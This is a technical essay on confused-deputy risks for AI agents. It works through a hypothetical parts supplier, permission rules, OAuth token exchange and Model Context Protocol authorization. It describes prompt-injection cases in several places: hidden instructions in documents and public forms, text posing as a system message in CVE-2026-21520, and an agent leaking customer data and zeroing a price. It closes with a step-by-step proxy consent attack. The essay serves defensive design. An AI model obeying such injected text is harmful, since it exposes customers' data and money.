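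This argument is strong when the threat is theft. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, software that routes companies' requests to language models and holds their keys. The attackers stole long-lived credentials from it, and he gives an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities. A confused deputy, however, uses its own credentials. A hijacked agent can request the next token from the broker as it would on an honest task, and the broker has to detect the hijacking. Hartman's design, an early draft, compares each request with the agent's usual behaviour and requires a person's approval for riskier ones. At Harbor, a refund that a caller wrongly talked the agent into would look like any other refund.

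Nik Kale makes a similar point in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. In his scenario, an agent summarises a document containing hidden instructions, then changes a customer's email address and triggers a password reset, even though every credential involved is narrow and short-lived. The broker also concentrates credentials in one place, as LiteLLM did. Hartman proposes splitting the broker so that the part that approves requests holds no credentials and the part that holds them can't approve anything.

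### Read or write access

Write access lets a confused agent change data as well as reveal it. Researchers at the security firm Tenable demonstrated both with a travel-booking agent in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). According to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, they filled the agent with dummy customer data, and a simple injected prompt made it disclose several customers' records, including credit card details, and set the price of a trip to $0. Read-only access would have prevented the price change, but the agent could still have leaked the card details.

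Read access is therefore not automatically safe. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that an agent becomes exploitable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that serves outside callers needs the last two to do its job, because it reads what callers write and replies to them. So Harbor can reduce the risk mainly by limiting how much private data the agent can reach. It can also remove outward channels that the agent doesn't need, such as the builder's mailbox.

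For the writes that remain, Kale recommends that the agent only draft each high-impact change and that a separate tool carry it out after checking the session's records. A person may also have to approve the change.

### Separate accounts for internal and outside use

Harbor's refund limit of $5,000 might make sense if its own staff also use the agent. If staff and customers share one service account, that account needs the staff's limit, and the agent then has the same limit when it handles outsiders' requests. Two accounts take more work to maintain, but they let Harbor set the limit for outsiders at $500 without lowering it for staff.

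This separation protects less against the indirect route. Capsule also tested Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, by placing instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the instructions took effect when an employee later asked the agent to review the enquiry, and that the agent could then retrieve customer records in bulk and email them out. Because an employee made the request, the agent would have carried out the attack using an account reserved for internal use. An internal agent that reads text from outsiders therefore needs narrow permissions too.

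### Agents that run on their builder's credentials

Sometimes the agent has no account of its own and uses the login of the person who built it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without programming, offers this as a standard option. Microsoft says in its documentation that a tool set up this way uses the credentials of the builder, or "maker", whoever is using the agent. It warns that a user may then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. At Tymshare, the person running the compiler lent it his permissions, whereas here the builder lends his to everyone who uses the agent. If the builder later gains access to more systems, the agent may gain it too.

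Much of the arrangement's appeal is probably its convenience. In January 2026, Jeremy Duffy described on Microsoft's support forum an agent meant to answer colleagues' questions with ServiceNow data. He had read-only access and wanted the agent to use it for everyone, which the maker-credentials setting allowed. This is harmless for some data, but the setting works the same way for sensitive data such as a customer database. Microsoft's *Configuring end user authentication*, an older page, recommends the builder's login for low-risk cases, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postcode.

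Alternatively, each user can sign in, so that the tool runs with that user's permissions. Copilot Studio enables both options by default, and administrators can switch the maker option off. Microsoft apparently postponed that control by about eleven months, since the copy of its notice in Handsontek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* gives a release date of 19 September 2025 and itelio's copy gives 25 August 2026.

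Switching the option off causes problems for outside callers. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because no user is there to sign in. Alder's purchasing agent would fail the same way unless Harbor had given it an account it could use without a person present. The control also blocks every other kind of stored credential, including API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to a service. It therefore rules out both the builder's personal login and a narrow account made specially for the agent, which is usually what the operator needs when the agent serves other companies.

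### The Copilot Studio flaw CVE-2026-21520

Capsule found a flaw in Copilot Studio on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. The vulnerable agents processed entries from forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. Public reports make it fairly clear who supplied the input and whose access the attack used, but they contain little about the patch.

VentureBeat reports that Capsule's researchers typed text disguised as a system message into a public comment field. The platform joined the comment directly to the agent's standing instructions, so a stranger's words could pass for the operator's, as with the careless template described earlier.

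In Capsule's test, the attack made the agent use its own connections to read customer data from SharePoint lists and email it to an outside address through Outlook. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data. The software meant to stop data leaks did not react, because the agent was allowed to perform the action that sent the email. Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reports whether the connections used the builder's login or another account, so the flaw does not prove that shared builder credentials are dangerous, but it shows that an outsider with no permissions could use whatever permissions the agent had.

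Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and confirms that an attacker needed no login, but does not describe the patch. In the same record, CISA lists no exploitation. According to CSO Online, Microsoft applied the patch on its own side and customers did not need to do anything. That suggests the patch did not change customers' connections, so an agent that could read a customer list and email any address could presumably still do both. Kale likewise writes that the patch closed one path for data to leave but did not fix the underlying problem.

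Microsoft's response to an earlier Copilot Studio injection supports the same conclusion. The researchers who reported that case wrote in a Cloud Security Alliance post that their tests indicated the fix was mainly a filter for malicious prompts.

Customers could have reduced the damage themselves. VentureBeat's advice includes restricting outgoing email to the organisation's own domains, which would have kept the email in Capsule's test from reaching the outside address. Capsule sells software that checks agents' actions and announced a funding round to coincide with its disclosure, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that patches are not enough. Still, customers can follow its recommendations to apply least privilege and limit outgoing email without buying its product.

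### What narrowing cannot decide

The agent has to keep some authority. Customers can't pay themselves from Harbor's bank account, so an agent that pays refunds needs a permission that no customer has. The compiler in Miller and colleagues' version of Hardy's story was in the same position because it had a legitimate reason to write to the billing file.

With the changes in the inventory table, all five of Alder's requests have the outcome Harbor wants. Three of the changes apply to every caller: the $500 limit, the refund tool with no bank account field, and the yes-or-no stock lookup. Request 2 instead fails because the loading software matched Alder to its own orders. To do that, the software needed a rule about which customer may see which records. Cutting the service account's permissions could not have supplied that rule.

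Where Harbor has no such rule, the narrowed agent can still pay the wrong party. Suppose a customer has a history of false claims, and its contract allows refunds only after a manager approves them. The customer's agent asks for a $300 refund. The amount is under the limit, the order belongs to the caller, and the money would go to the account on file, so the service account's permissions allow the payment. Harbor could lower the limit to zero, but then no customer could get a refund through the agent.

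## Deciding what each caller may have done

To stop the $300 refund, Harbor needs per-caller permissions, which are rules for what the agent may do for a particular caller and with which data. That customer's rule would allow a refund only with a manager's approval on record. Harbor also has to decide how to combine the caller's permissions with the agent's own, and the obvious way is slightly too strict.

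### Three rules and five requests

Let P(agent) be the set of actions that the service account can carry out. Let P(caller) be the set of actions that the caller may carry out or claim in its own right, for instance through the portal. There are three candidate rules for allowing an action x:

- Rule A allows x if x ∈ P(agent).
- Rule B, the intersection rule, allows x if x ∈ P(agent) ∩ P(caller).
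- Rule C allows x if x ∈ P(agent) ∩ (P(caller) ∪ O(caller)).

O(caller) is a written list of offered operations, which are actions Harbor has chosen to perform for this caller under the agent's own authority. Each entry states its conditions.

Suppose the agent has its original, untrimmed service account again, so that we can see what each rule contributes by itself. Harbor's engineer records two permissions for Alder, to read its own orders and to claim refunds of up to $500 on them. The list of offered operations has one entry, which lets the agent answer yes or no when a customer asks whether a named part is in stock.

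| Request from Alder's agent | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | What Harbor wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Status of Alder's own order | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2. Price another customer paid | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3. $480 refund to a new bank account | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| 4. $2,000 refund on Alder's own order | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5. Whether a part is in stock | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |

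Rule A gets two of the five right, rule B three and rule C four.

Trimming alone can't repair Rule A, because the rule doesn't depend on who is asking. Suppose Alder and a competitor both ask for the status of the same Alder order. The operation and the order are identical, so a rule that depends only on those two things must give both callers the same answer. *Proof-of-Continuity* proves the general case in one line, using the fact that a function returns equal outputs for equal inputs. The session-by-session narrowing described earlier avoids the problem only because the loading software uses the customer number, which makes the result depend on the caller.

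Rule B is close to current practice among companies that sell access controls for agents. In *Who's Driving?*, a talk about one such product from the start-up Runlayer, Inckot describes software that checks every tool call against both the agent's policies and the user's, and refuses the call if either set forbids it. He calls this the "kill switch" for the confused deputy in his slides. This check stops requests 2 and 4, and it would have stopped the user who named BILL. Siu and colleagues reach a similar rule through formal analysis. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and they write that the agent should act with the employee's permissions, not its own.

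The drawback of rule B is that it refuses request 5, because Alder cannot read the stock table. Harbor could fix this by giving Alder permission to read the table, but Alder could then read all of it, through the portal as well as through the agent. An offered operation gives Alder only one answer about one part, and only through the agent.

P(caller) must also include actions that Alder is entitled to have Harbor perform, which is why the definition above says "or claim". Alder can't do anything directly to the refund system, so if P(caller) contained only direct actions, rule B would refuse even a proper $300 refund to the account on file.

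Request 3 passes rules B and C because they don't restrict where the refund goes. The portal's refund form has no field for a bank account, so an engineer copying out Alder's permissions could easily miss that restriction. The resulting rule, "refunds up to $500 on own orders", allows a $480 refund to any account. Harbor has to add the destination to the rule and use a per-call check to enforce it on the tool call's arguments.

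Rule C always falls between the other two. With an empty list it is the same as rule B, and with a list of everything the agent can do it is the same as rule A, so how well it works depends entirely on the list.

### Testing the definitions on the statistics file

The refusal of request 5 is related to a flaw in the usual definition of a confused deputy. The first definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* requires only that a user's request lead the deputy to exercise a privilege the user lacks. This fits the loss of the billing file, but it also fits every ordinary run of Hardy's compiler, because the user started the compiler and it then wrote to STAT, where the user could not write. By this definition, the compiler was a confused deputy as soon as it began collecting statistics, before anyone had named BILL.

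One difference between the two writes is who picked the target. The programmers built the name STAT into the compiler, while the user typed the name BILL. A natural condition to add is that the request must designate the target. Hardy's aside that the statistics file needs protection too suggests a good test of this condition. A user could have typed STAT as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler would then have written to the same file, with the same permission, as on an honest run. Checking whether the request designated the file distinguishes these two cases, which a list of sensitive files could not do.

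In addition to designation, the definition must require that the requester is not entitled to bring the action about. A customer who tells a payment company to pay a shop designates the shop and lacks the company's access to the banking system, but has done nothing wrong.

*Proof-of-Continuity* adds both conditions in a later section. It defines the requester's authority as what the requester may cause, directly or through others, and calls a deputy an "open passthrough" when it applies its authority to a target that the request designated, for an action the requester was not entitled to cause. Here is how the repaired definition handles the cases so far:

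| Case | Did the request pick the target? | Was the requester entitled to cause it? | Confused deputy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler adds its statistics to STAT | No | Makes no difference | No |
| Compiler writes debugging output over BILL | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compiler writes debugging output over STAT | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payment company pays the shop a customer chose | Yes | Yes | No |
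| Harbor's agent looks up a part for Alder | Yes | Only if Harbor offers this | Depends on Harbor's list |

In the last row, the definition gives the right answer once somebody has decided what Alder may cause, but it contains no method for deciding, so Harbor would still have to write the list. The paper treats the translation from one system's permissions to another's as a policy supplied from outside, so an overly generous policy counts as a mistake in the policy and not as a confused deputy. Its theorem that the fault is impossible in a valid execution also takes that policy as given.

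Siu and colleagues add neither condition. For them, a confused deputy occurs when the agent accesses a resource that it may reach but the authenticated user may not. The statistics write and the stock answer both meet that definition. They also classify the fault as a failure of source authorisation, which is odd, because their formula for that property is satisfied whenever the instruction comes from an authenticated user. Data isolation is the property in their formula that catches the salary request. An operator could avoid the false alarm by adding a small stock-answering tool to the permission graph as its own resource and linking Alder to it. The tool would then read a table that its user may not read, so Harbor would have moved the exception into the tool, where somebody would still have to approve it.

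Exempting the deputy's own housekeeping also creates a loophole. Harbor's agent may need to write to its own log, but no customer has permission to write there, so rule B taken literally would block the write. If the exemption covers anything the agent does on its own account, a caller can try to persuade the model that a harmful action is housekeeping. *Proof-of-Continuity* lists this among its open problems, because a manipulated program could classify an action caused by a request as one the program started itself, and so escape the caller's limits.

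With a compiler the boundary was clear because a file name came either from the code or from the user's command. A language model chooses most of its arguments after reading the caller's text, and it is hard to be sure that the text did not influence a given choice. It is therefore safer to count an action as housekeeping only if somebody fixed its target in ordinary code before the request arrived. Adding a line to one particular log would qualify.

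### The same choice in Java

Programmers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when web browsers began to run Java programs downloaded from web pages. The downloaded code ran in the same process as the browser's own libraries, which could open files and network connections. When a downloaded program called a library procedure that opened a file, the question was whether the program's permissions or the library's should apply. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes and formalises the solution that Netscape, Microsoft and Sun had all adopted.

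When one procedure calls another, the computer adds a record called a frame to a list, the call stack, and removes it when the procedure returns. The stack therefore lists everyone currently waiting for the result. Before a dangerous operation, the system searches these frames from newest to oldest:

1. If the code in a frame has no permission for the operation, the system refuses.
2. If the code has permission and has explicitly enabled its privilege for the operation, the system allows it and stops searching.
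3. If the code has explicitly disabled the privilege, the system refuses.
4. Otherwise the search moves on to the next older frame.

Number the frames from F₁, the oldest, to Fₙ, the newest, and let Fₖ be the newest frame that enabled its privilege. Leaving aside the disabling step, the system allows the operation T when

T ∈ P(Fₖ) ∩ … ∩ P(Fₙ)

If no frame has enabled its privilege, the search runs through the whole stack. Sun and Microsoft then allowed the operation, so their default was the intersection of all the callers' permissions. Netscape refused it, so in its browser some code always had to enable its privilege explicitly.

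Hardy's compiler would have worked correctly under this scheme. It enables its privilege just before writing the statistics, so the search stops at the compiler's own frame and the write succeeds. It enables nothing before writing the debugging output, so the search continues to the user's frame, which has no permission for BILL, and Java refuses the write. Tymshare's "switch hats" call also let the programmer choose which authority to use, but the combined authority applied if the programmer forgot to choose. In Java, forgetting to enable a privilege leads to a refusal, which somebody will notice and report.

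Rule C has the same structure. The intersection is the default, but in an offered operation, Harbor's code asserts its own authority and the caller's permissions no longer matter. The asserting code must itself have the permission, because step 1 comes before step 2, just as every version of the rule includes P(agent).

Two details of the Java design carry over to agents, and the first is who may assert. In the simplified version that Wallach and Felten explain first, untrusted code can never enable a privilege. Likewise, an agent's model must not be able to assert on its own initiative, because callers can influence it by talking to it. Harbor's programmers have to put the assertion in the stock tool instead. The tool must also assert only for the lookup it was built for. If it turned on access to the whole stock table and then ran whatever query the caller sent, the caller could misuse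 the tool's authority, as happened with Hardy's compiler.

The second is that a frame disappears when its procedure returns, so the check misses anyone whose influence came through a finished call. If Harbor's lookup tool has already returned an order record containing the haulier's delivery note, the haulier is not among the parties waiting for a result, even if the note led the model to its next step. Intersecting the callers' permissions therefore does little on the indirect route. *Proof-of-Continuity* points to a 2003 proposal, history-based access control, in which the available authority depends on everything that has run so far. Harbor's agent reads delivery notes all day, and an agent version would have to treat each haulier as a participant from the moment the model reads its note.

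Stack inspection also proved hard to reason about. In *Stack Inspection*, the Microsoft researchers Fournet and Gordon call its semantics complex and subtle, and they study variants with simpler properties. Harbor has an easier task because its chain contains a few parties rather than hundreds of procedures, but each handover to another agent lengthens the chain.

### The company, the person behind it, or both

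So far "the caller" has meant Alder Works. But an employee usually starts the exchange, and Alder's employees don't all have the same authority. Should Harbor intersect its permissions with the company's, the employee's, or both?

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) presents a logic for this kind of question, and Wallach and Felten later used part of it to analyse Java. In this logic, "A says s" means that A supports the statement s, which may still be false. "A speaks for B" means that one may treat anything A says as if B had said it. "B quoting A" describes B reporting that A said something.

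Suppose Harbor issued a token K to Alder alone. A message arrives with K, asking for a refund and adding that the purchasing manager wants it. Then:

1. K speaks for Alder, because Harbor issued it to Alder.
2. K says that the manager says "pay".
3. Therefore Alder says that the manager says "pay".

In this logic, Harbor cannot derive "the manager says pay" from line 3. For that, Harbor needs evidence from the manager, such as a signed certificate authorizing Alder's agent to act for him. Abadi and colleagues write the combined party as "B for A", here the agent for the manager, and treat it as separate from both, so an operator can give it its own permissions.

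Those permissions can be smaller or larger than the person's. In one of their examples, a file server refuses a user's files to a workstation known to be malicious, even though the user has logged in there. The server may also let a trusted machine read a program file that the user may run but not read, on the understanding that the machine will run the program without showing him the file. This is an offered operation, described decades before anyone built an agent like Harbor's. The logic can express either choice but doesn't determine which to use, and they conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention".

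For Harbor the options look like this, leaving offered operations aside:

| Rule | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| P(agent) ∩ P(Alder) | A warehouse clerk at Alder can claim refunds that Alder reserves for its manager |
| P(agent) ∩ P(person) | A bookkeeper who works for both Alder and a competitor can read the competitor's orders through Alder's agent |
| P(agent) ∩ P(Alder) ∩ P(person) | Harbor has to know what Alder allows each of its employees to do |

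The rule should always include the company's permissions, since leaving them out lets one customer's data reach another. Whether it should also include the person's permissions is an open question. Harbor's portal doesn't distinguish between Alder's employees, so it has no record of who may do what. Surapani and colleagues describe the general problem of a service that trusts the platform calling it but doesn't know the person behind the call. They list unsettled questions, including whom to trust about a person's role, how one company's rules map onto another's permissions, and how quickly partners learn that someone has lost a role. For example, if Alder dismisses the clerk on Monday, Harbor may not find out until Friday.

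Harbor can still use a name it hasn't verified, as long as the name can only narrow the permission. If Harbor allows only what both Alder and the claimed person may do, a false name can at worst undo the extra restriction, and the result never exceeds what Alder itself may have. Wallach and Felten prove the corresponding point for calls between computers. A dishonest machine can report any chain of approvals it likes, but no false report gives it more authority than truthfully asking under its own. The unverified name does very little to protect Alder, though, because the clerk's agent can supply the manager's name.

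A workable policy is to limit every request to the company's permissions and let each customer choose which operations also require proof of who is asking. Alder loses little by not requiring that proof for refunds to the account on file, because the money goes to Alder whoever asked. If Harbor later lets its agent change delivery addresses, a clerk could have goods sent to his own house, so Alder would probably want to require the manager's certificate.

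The two formal papers are of little help here. Siu and colleagues state that their framework covers one agent acting for one authenticated user and does not fully address several parties with different permissions. *Proof-of-Continuity* models a single line of requests and leaves cases where two lines join for later work, as they would if a refund needed both companies' approval. The 1993 logic handles joint approval. It can express two parties making the same request, and an operator can accept the request from the pair without trusting either one alone.

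### Callers with no account

A stranger who writes to Harbor's agent has no permissions, so P(caller) is empty and rule B refuses everything. Rule C allows only the operations that Harbor offers to anyone. These might include giving the opening hours and showing the public catalogue, and perhaps answering the stock question.

An operator can easily get rule A by accident. Inckot's product has three modes: a logged-in person gets that person's permissions, an agent acting for a person gets the intersection of the person's permissions and its own, and a standalone agent gets only its own. An agent that serves people without accounts has no user to intersect with, so an engineer might well run it in standalone mode. Every stranger can then use all of the service account's permissions through the agent. Standalone mode is fine for a nightly job that no outsider can influence, but for an agent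 that takes requests from the public, the operator needs to create an explicit "anyone" caller with its own short list of permitted actions.

Harbor should put an operation on that list only if it would accept the result even if the caller were a competitor or a thief. Answering questions about stock may fail this test, though it suits customers, because a competitor could ask about every part and rebuild the stock table.

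Account recovery is harder because the caller claims to own an account but can't yet prove it. Meta's support assistant faced this problem with every Instagram user who had lost access. Treating the caller as the owner assumes what recovery is supposed to establish, while treating them as a stranger under rule B makes recovery impossible. An offered operation can avoid both problems. "Send a reset code to the address already on the account" is fairly safe to perform for anyone, because a thief who triggers it only causes the owner to get an unexpected email. "Send a reset code to an address the caller supplies" is safe only for the proven owner. A loosely written list would describe both as "help the user recover the account".

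### Writing and maintaining the list

Each offered operation gives callers something that the intersection rule would refuse, so somebody at Harbor should have to justify it. The engineer who builds the agent is a poor choice to decide alone. She can tell whether the stock tool works, but the stock manager knows whether a yes-or-no answer would help a competitor. A reasonable division is that the person responsible for the data or the money approves the entry, and the engineer turns it into a condition that software can test. Harbor's list might begin like this:

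| Offered operation | For whom | Conditions | Approved by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether a part is in stock | Customers | One named part, yes or no only | Stock manager |
| Pay a refund between $500 and $2,000 | Customers | Own order, account on file, and a Harbor refund clerk approves the same refund | Head of finance |
| Send a login reset code | Anyone | Only to the email address on file | Accounts team |

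The refund entry is a joint approval of the kind the 1993 logic describes, and it gives Alder a proper way to get the $2,000 it asked for in request 4.

Harbor should write one entry that covers all 400 customers instead of a separate list for each, because software can check the condition "own order" for any of them from the order record. Only exceptions need individual rules, such as the customer with a history of false claims. A language model could draft entries from a contract, but a person should review them before they take effect. Surapani and colleagues report a similar position in earlier work on agent delegation, that permissions written in natural language have to become access-control settings that someone can review.

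Rule C has an advantage when the agent changes. If an engineer connects the agent to the payroll system, rule A immediately makes payroll available to every caller. Under rule C nothing changes for outsiders, because no customer has payroll permissions and the list has no payroll entry for them. The remaining danger is that an entry's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. If a new version of the stock tool returns quantities and supplier names along with the yes or no, the old approval covers much more than the stock manager agreed to. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval whenever an operator adds a tool, changes the description of a tool's inputs and outputs, or lets an agent hand work to another.

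Long lists bring back the trouble Tymshare had with its ever-growing rules for opening files. Harbor's list could have the same problem if its entries describe broad categories, such as "anything that helps a customer with an order". Entries that name one operation are easier to check and remove. Deleting an entry by mistake returns that operation to the intersection rule, so a request is refused and the customer will probably complain. An entry left in by mistake may produce no complaint, since the callers who benefit from it have no reason to report it.

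## Carrying the caller's identity to the systems behind the agent

A program applying rule C can refuse Alder a competitor's price only if it has reliable information that Alder is asking. Harbor's login software has that information because it checked Alder's token. The order database doesn't, because the query arrives under the agent's service account and looks the same whether Alder or the competitor prompted it. The database can therefore apply only rule A, which tests whether the agent may read the order.

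Harbor could apply rule C entirely in the software around the agent, as the loading software described earlier does for orders, but then every tool has to repeat the check. If Harbor's engineers write ten tools and forget the check in one, that tool can reach all 12,000 orders, and no system behind it will block the request. If the database received Alder's identity with each query, it could also reject unauthorized queries, and both checks would have to fail before Alder saw the price.

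### Three credentials the agent could send

The agent's software can send the database its own service account, the token that Alder's agent presented, or a new token that names Alder as the party served and the agent as the party acting. Suppose the systems behind the agent apply Harbor's rules to whichever parties the credential names, and the agent's own software checks nothing:

| Credential | Parties it names | Requests 2 and 4 (another customer's price, $2,000 refund) | Request 5 (stock question) |
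| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service account | The agent | Both succeed | Answered |
| Alder's token, forwarded | Alder | Both fail | Refused |
| New token | Alder and the agent | Both fail | Answered, if Harbor has a rule for the agent acting for Alder |

Request 3, the refund to a new bank account, has the same result in every row. The refund service can compare the destination with the account on file without any information about the caller. If it doesn't, the payment will succeed no matter which credential is used.

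Forwarding Alder's token takes little work and tells the database whose orders to return. But the database then has to accept a token that Harbor issued for use with the agent, so any other program that gets hold of that token can use it at the database too. The database also can't distinguish the agent from Alder. Harbor therefore can't hold the agent to fewer permissions than Alder has, and if a hijacked agent copies all 30 of Alder's orders at night, the database log shows that Alder copied them.

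A new token avoids the reuse problem but can still hide the agent. OAuth is a family of standards for giving one program limited access to another on somebody's behalf. One of these standards, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only the caller, so the receiving system can't tell the agent from the caller. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token records that it is acting for the caller.

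### The token for an Alder request

Token exchange needs an authorization server, the program that issues tokens and that other systems trust to do so. Suppose Harbor runs one, and Alder's agent asks for the status of one of Alder's own orders. The exchange goes as follows:

1. Alder's agent sends its request along with the token that Harbor issued to Alder. This token names Alder as its subject. It also has a field called `may_act`, which names Harbor's order agent as a party allowed to act for Alder.
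2. Harbor's software sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token is Alder's, and identifies the party served. The actor token identifies the order agent. The request also names the order database as the place where the agent will use the new token, and asks for permission to read orders.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and compares the actor with the `may_act` field. Its own policy then determines whether to issue anything.
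4. If the policy allows it, the server returns a new token, which the agent's software sends to the database with the query.

Decoded, the new token would look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "harbor-auth",
  "aud": "harbor-order-database",
  "sub": "alder-works",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1791367260,
  "act": { "sub": "harbor-order-agent" }
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, and `aud` names the audience, the system that should accept the token. `sub` is the subject and `act` is the actor. `scope` limits the token to reading orders, so the refund service could reject it for its scope as well as its audience. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:01 UTC on 7 October 2026. If the server issued the token at 10:00, it lasts one minute, as in one of the examples that Jones and colleagues give.

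The database can now apply rule B by checking what Alder may read and what the order agent may read. It can also apply rule C if Harbor writes a rule that lets the stock tool look up one part when acting for a customer, although neither the customer nor a general query from the agent may read the table. The stock tool acting for a customer is the combined party "B for A" from the 1993 logic, with a token to carry it. The standard defines the fields and leaves access decisions, including which rule to use, to the receiving system, with one restriction discussed below.

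An engineer can easily set up impersonation by accident because the actor token is optional. Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible when the request contains only a subject token, yet their first worked example is such a request. An engineer who copies it would get a token with no `act` field. The database would still return the right orders, so ordinary testing probably wouldn't reveal the omission.

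The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Harbor cancels Alder's token at ten o'clock, a database token issued a moment earlier normally keeps working until it expires. This hardly matters when the token lasts one minute, but the token in another of the standard's examples lasts an hour.

The new token is also usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. If a thief copies it from a log and presents it, the `act` field will still name the order agent. Harbor can make stolen copies useless by binding the token to a secret key that only the agent's software holds. Harbor should also keep the tokens and the exchange in ordinary software, for the same reason that the loading software must not take the customer number from the model.

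On the indirect route, the token limits the damage but does not prevent it. If the haulier's delivery note hijacks the agent during Alder's session, the software will still attach Alder's token to the resulting query, so the agent can read only Alder's orders.

### When a middle agent leaves the caller out

Harbor's order agent sometimes asks the shipping agent for a delivery date, and the shipping agent looks it up in the delivery records. A delegation token can carry the whole chain, because the standard allows one `act` field inside another:

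```
{
  "aud": "harbor-delivery-records",
  "sub": "alder-works",
  "act": {
    "sub": "harbor-shipping-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "harbor-order-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the one making the call and the inner one came before it. Now suppose the shipping agent instead requests a fresh token in its own name, which takes less code:

```
{
  "aud": "harbor-delivery-records",
  "sub": "harbor-shipping-agent"
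}
```

This token is valid, but it no longer identifies Alder. The delivery records system therefore can't restrict its answers to Alder's orders, and the shipping agent can fetch any customer's delivery address. If Harbor suspends Alder's account, these queries still go through because nothing in them refers to Alder. An investigator who later tries to find out who requested an address will find only the shipping agent's name, unless the agents' own logs connect the calls.

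If a request arrives without the caller's name, later systems can't recover it, but they can reject the request. Harbor could configure its delivery records to reject any token whose subject is one of its own agents, except for a few listed background jobs such as the nightly stock count. If an agent skips the token exchange, the request then fails visibly instead of silently widening access.

Even the full chain of actors does not ensure that every agent's limits are enforced. Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to decide based only on the token's main fields and the current actor, with earlier actors listed for information. Suppose Harbor lets the order agent read delivery dates and lets the shipping agent change delivery addresses as well. When the order agent passes on a task, the delivery records system may apply Alder's permissions and the shipping agent's, but under the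 standard it must ignore the order agent's read-only limit. That limit applies only if the authorization server writes it into the new token's `scope`, which the standard does not require. The next section covers another way to handle this, using tokens that carry narrowed permissions with them.

### Audience checks in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, in which a client on the agent's side calls a server that offers tools. The revision of 28 July 2026 forbids forwarding tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it intends to call whenever it requests a token. The server must verify that the token was issued for it, and it may not accept or pass on any other token. If the server calls another system, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires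 it to use a separate token from that system's authorization server.

Suppose a contractor runs a returns forum for Harbor's customers, and the forum and the order tools both trust Harbor's authorization server. Alder logs in to the forum, and an attacker breaks into the forum's computer and copies Alder's token. Without an audience check, the attacker could present the token to the order tools, which would accept it as a genuine token with Alder as the subject. With the check, the tools reject it because its audience is the forum.

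Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why passing tokens on does harm even when nobody has stolen one. The system behind the server may trust a token on the assumption that the server already checked it. Per-client rate limits can stop working because they depend on knowing which service the token was for. Logs may attribute a request to the wrong party. These are good reasons for the ban, and they apply equally to an order database behind Harbor's agent.

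The ban doesn't ensure that the database receives Alder's identity, however. A server must use a separate token for the system behind it, but the rules don't require that token to name the caller. Harbor's server could check Alder's token properly and then query the database under its own account without breaking the protocol, which is the arrangement in the first row of the table. To carry Alder's identity to the database, Harbor has to add something like token exchange itself.

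The protocol also makes authorization optional. Servers reached over the web should follow the rules above if they support authorization. A server running on the same machine as the agent should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means using one stored account.

A token's permissions can also grow during a session. When a client lacks permission for an operation, the server replies with the scopes the operation requires. The Model Context Protocol recommends that the client then request a new token covering both these scopes and the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. But an agent that starts by reading orders and later claims one refund may keep both permissions for the rest of the session, unless Harbor's authorization server doesn't combine them.

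The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so servers now handle each request independently. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished refund, gives the client a handle (a reference number) and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. If Alder's refund has the handle R-2207 and a competitor's agent sends the same handle, a server that checks only the handle will open Alder's refund. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing each handle under the user identified in the verified token. ServiceNow made a similar mistake when it let an email address select the account.

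### The protocol's own confused deputy

The protocol's documents use the term "confused deputy" mainly for a different flaw. It affects a proxy, meaning a server that connects many agents to another company's service. Suppose Dana, a buyer at Alder, uses a proxy to let her agent work with an online file store. The flaw needs four conditions:

- The proxy has one fixed client identity at the file store, whichever agent it is working for.
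- Any agent can register itself with the proxy.
- The file store sets a cookie in Dana's browser after she first approves the proxy.
- The proxy doesn't ask Dana to approve each agent separately.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Dana connects her own agent through the proxy and approves the proxy on the file store's consent screen.
2. The file store sets the cookie, which records that Dana has approved the proxy's client identity.
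3. An attacker registers a program with the proxy, giving an address of his own for the reply, and sends Dana a link that starts a new connection.
4. Dana clicks the link, and her browser sends the cookie to the file store.
5. The file store recognises the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The proxy receives the file store's approval and sends a one-time code of its own to the attacker's address.
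7. The attacker trades this code for a token that the proxy accepts.
8. He can now reach Dana's files through the proxy.

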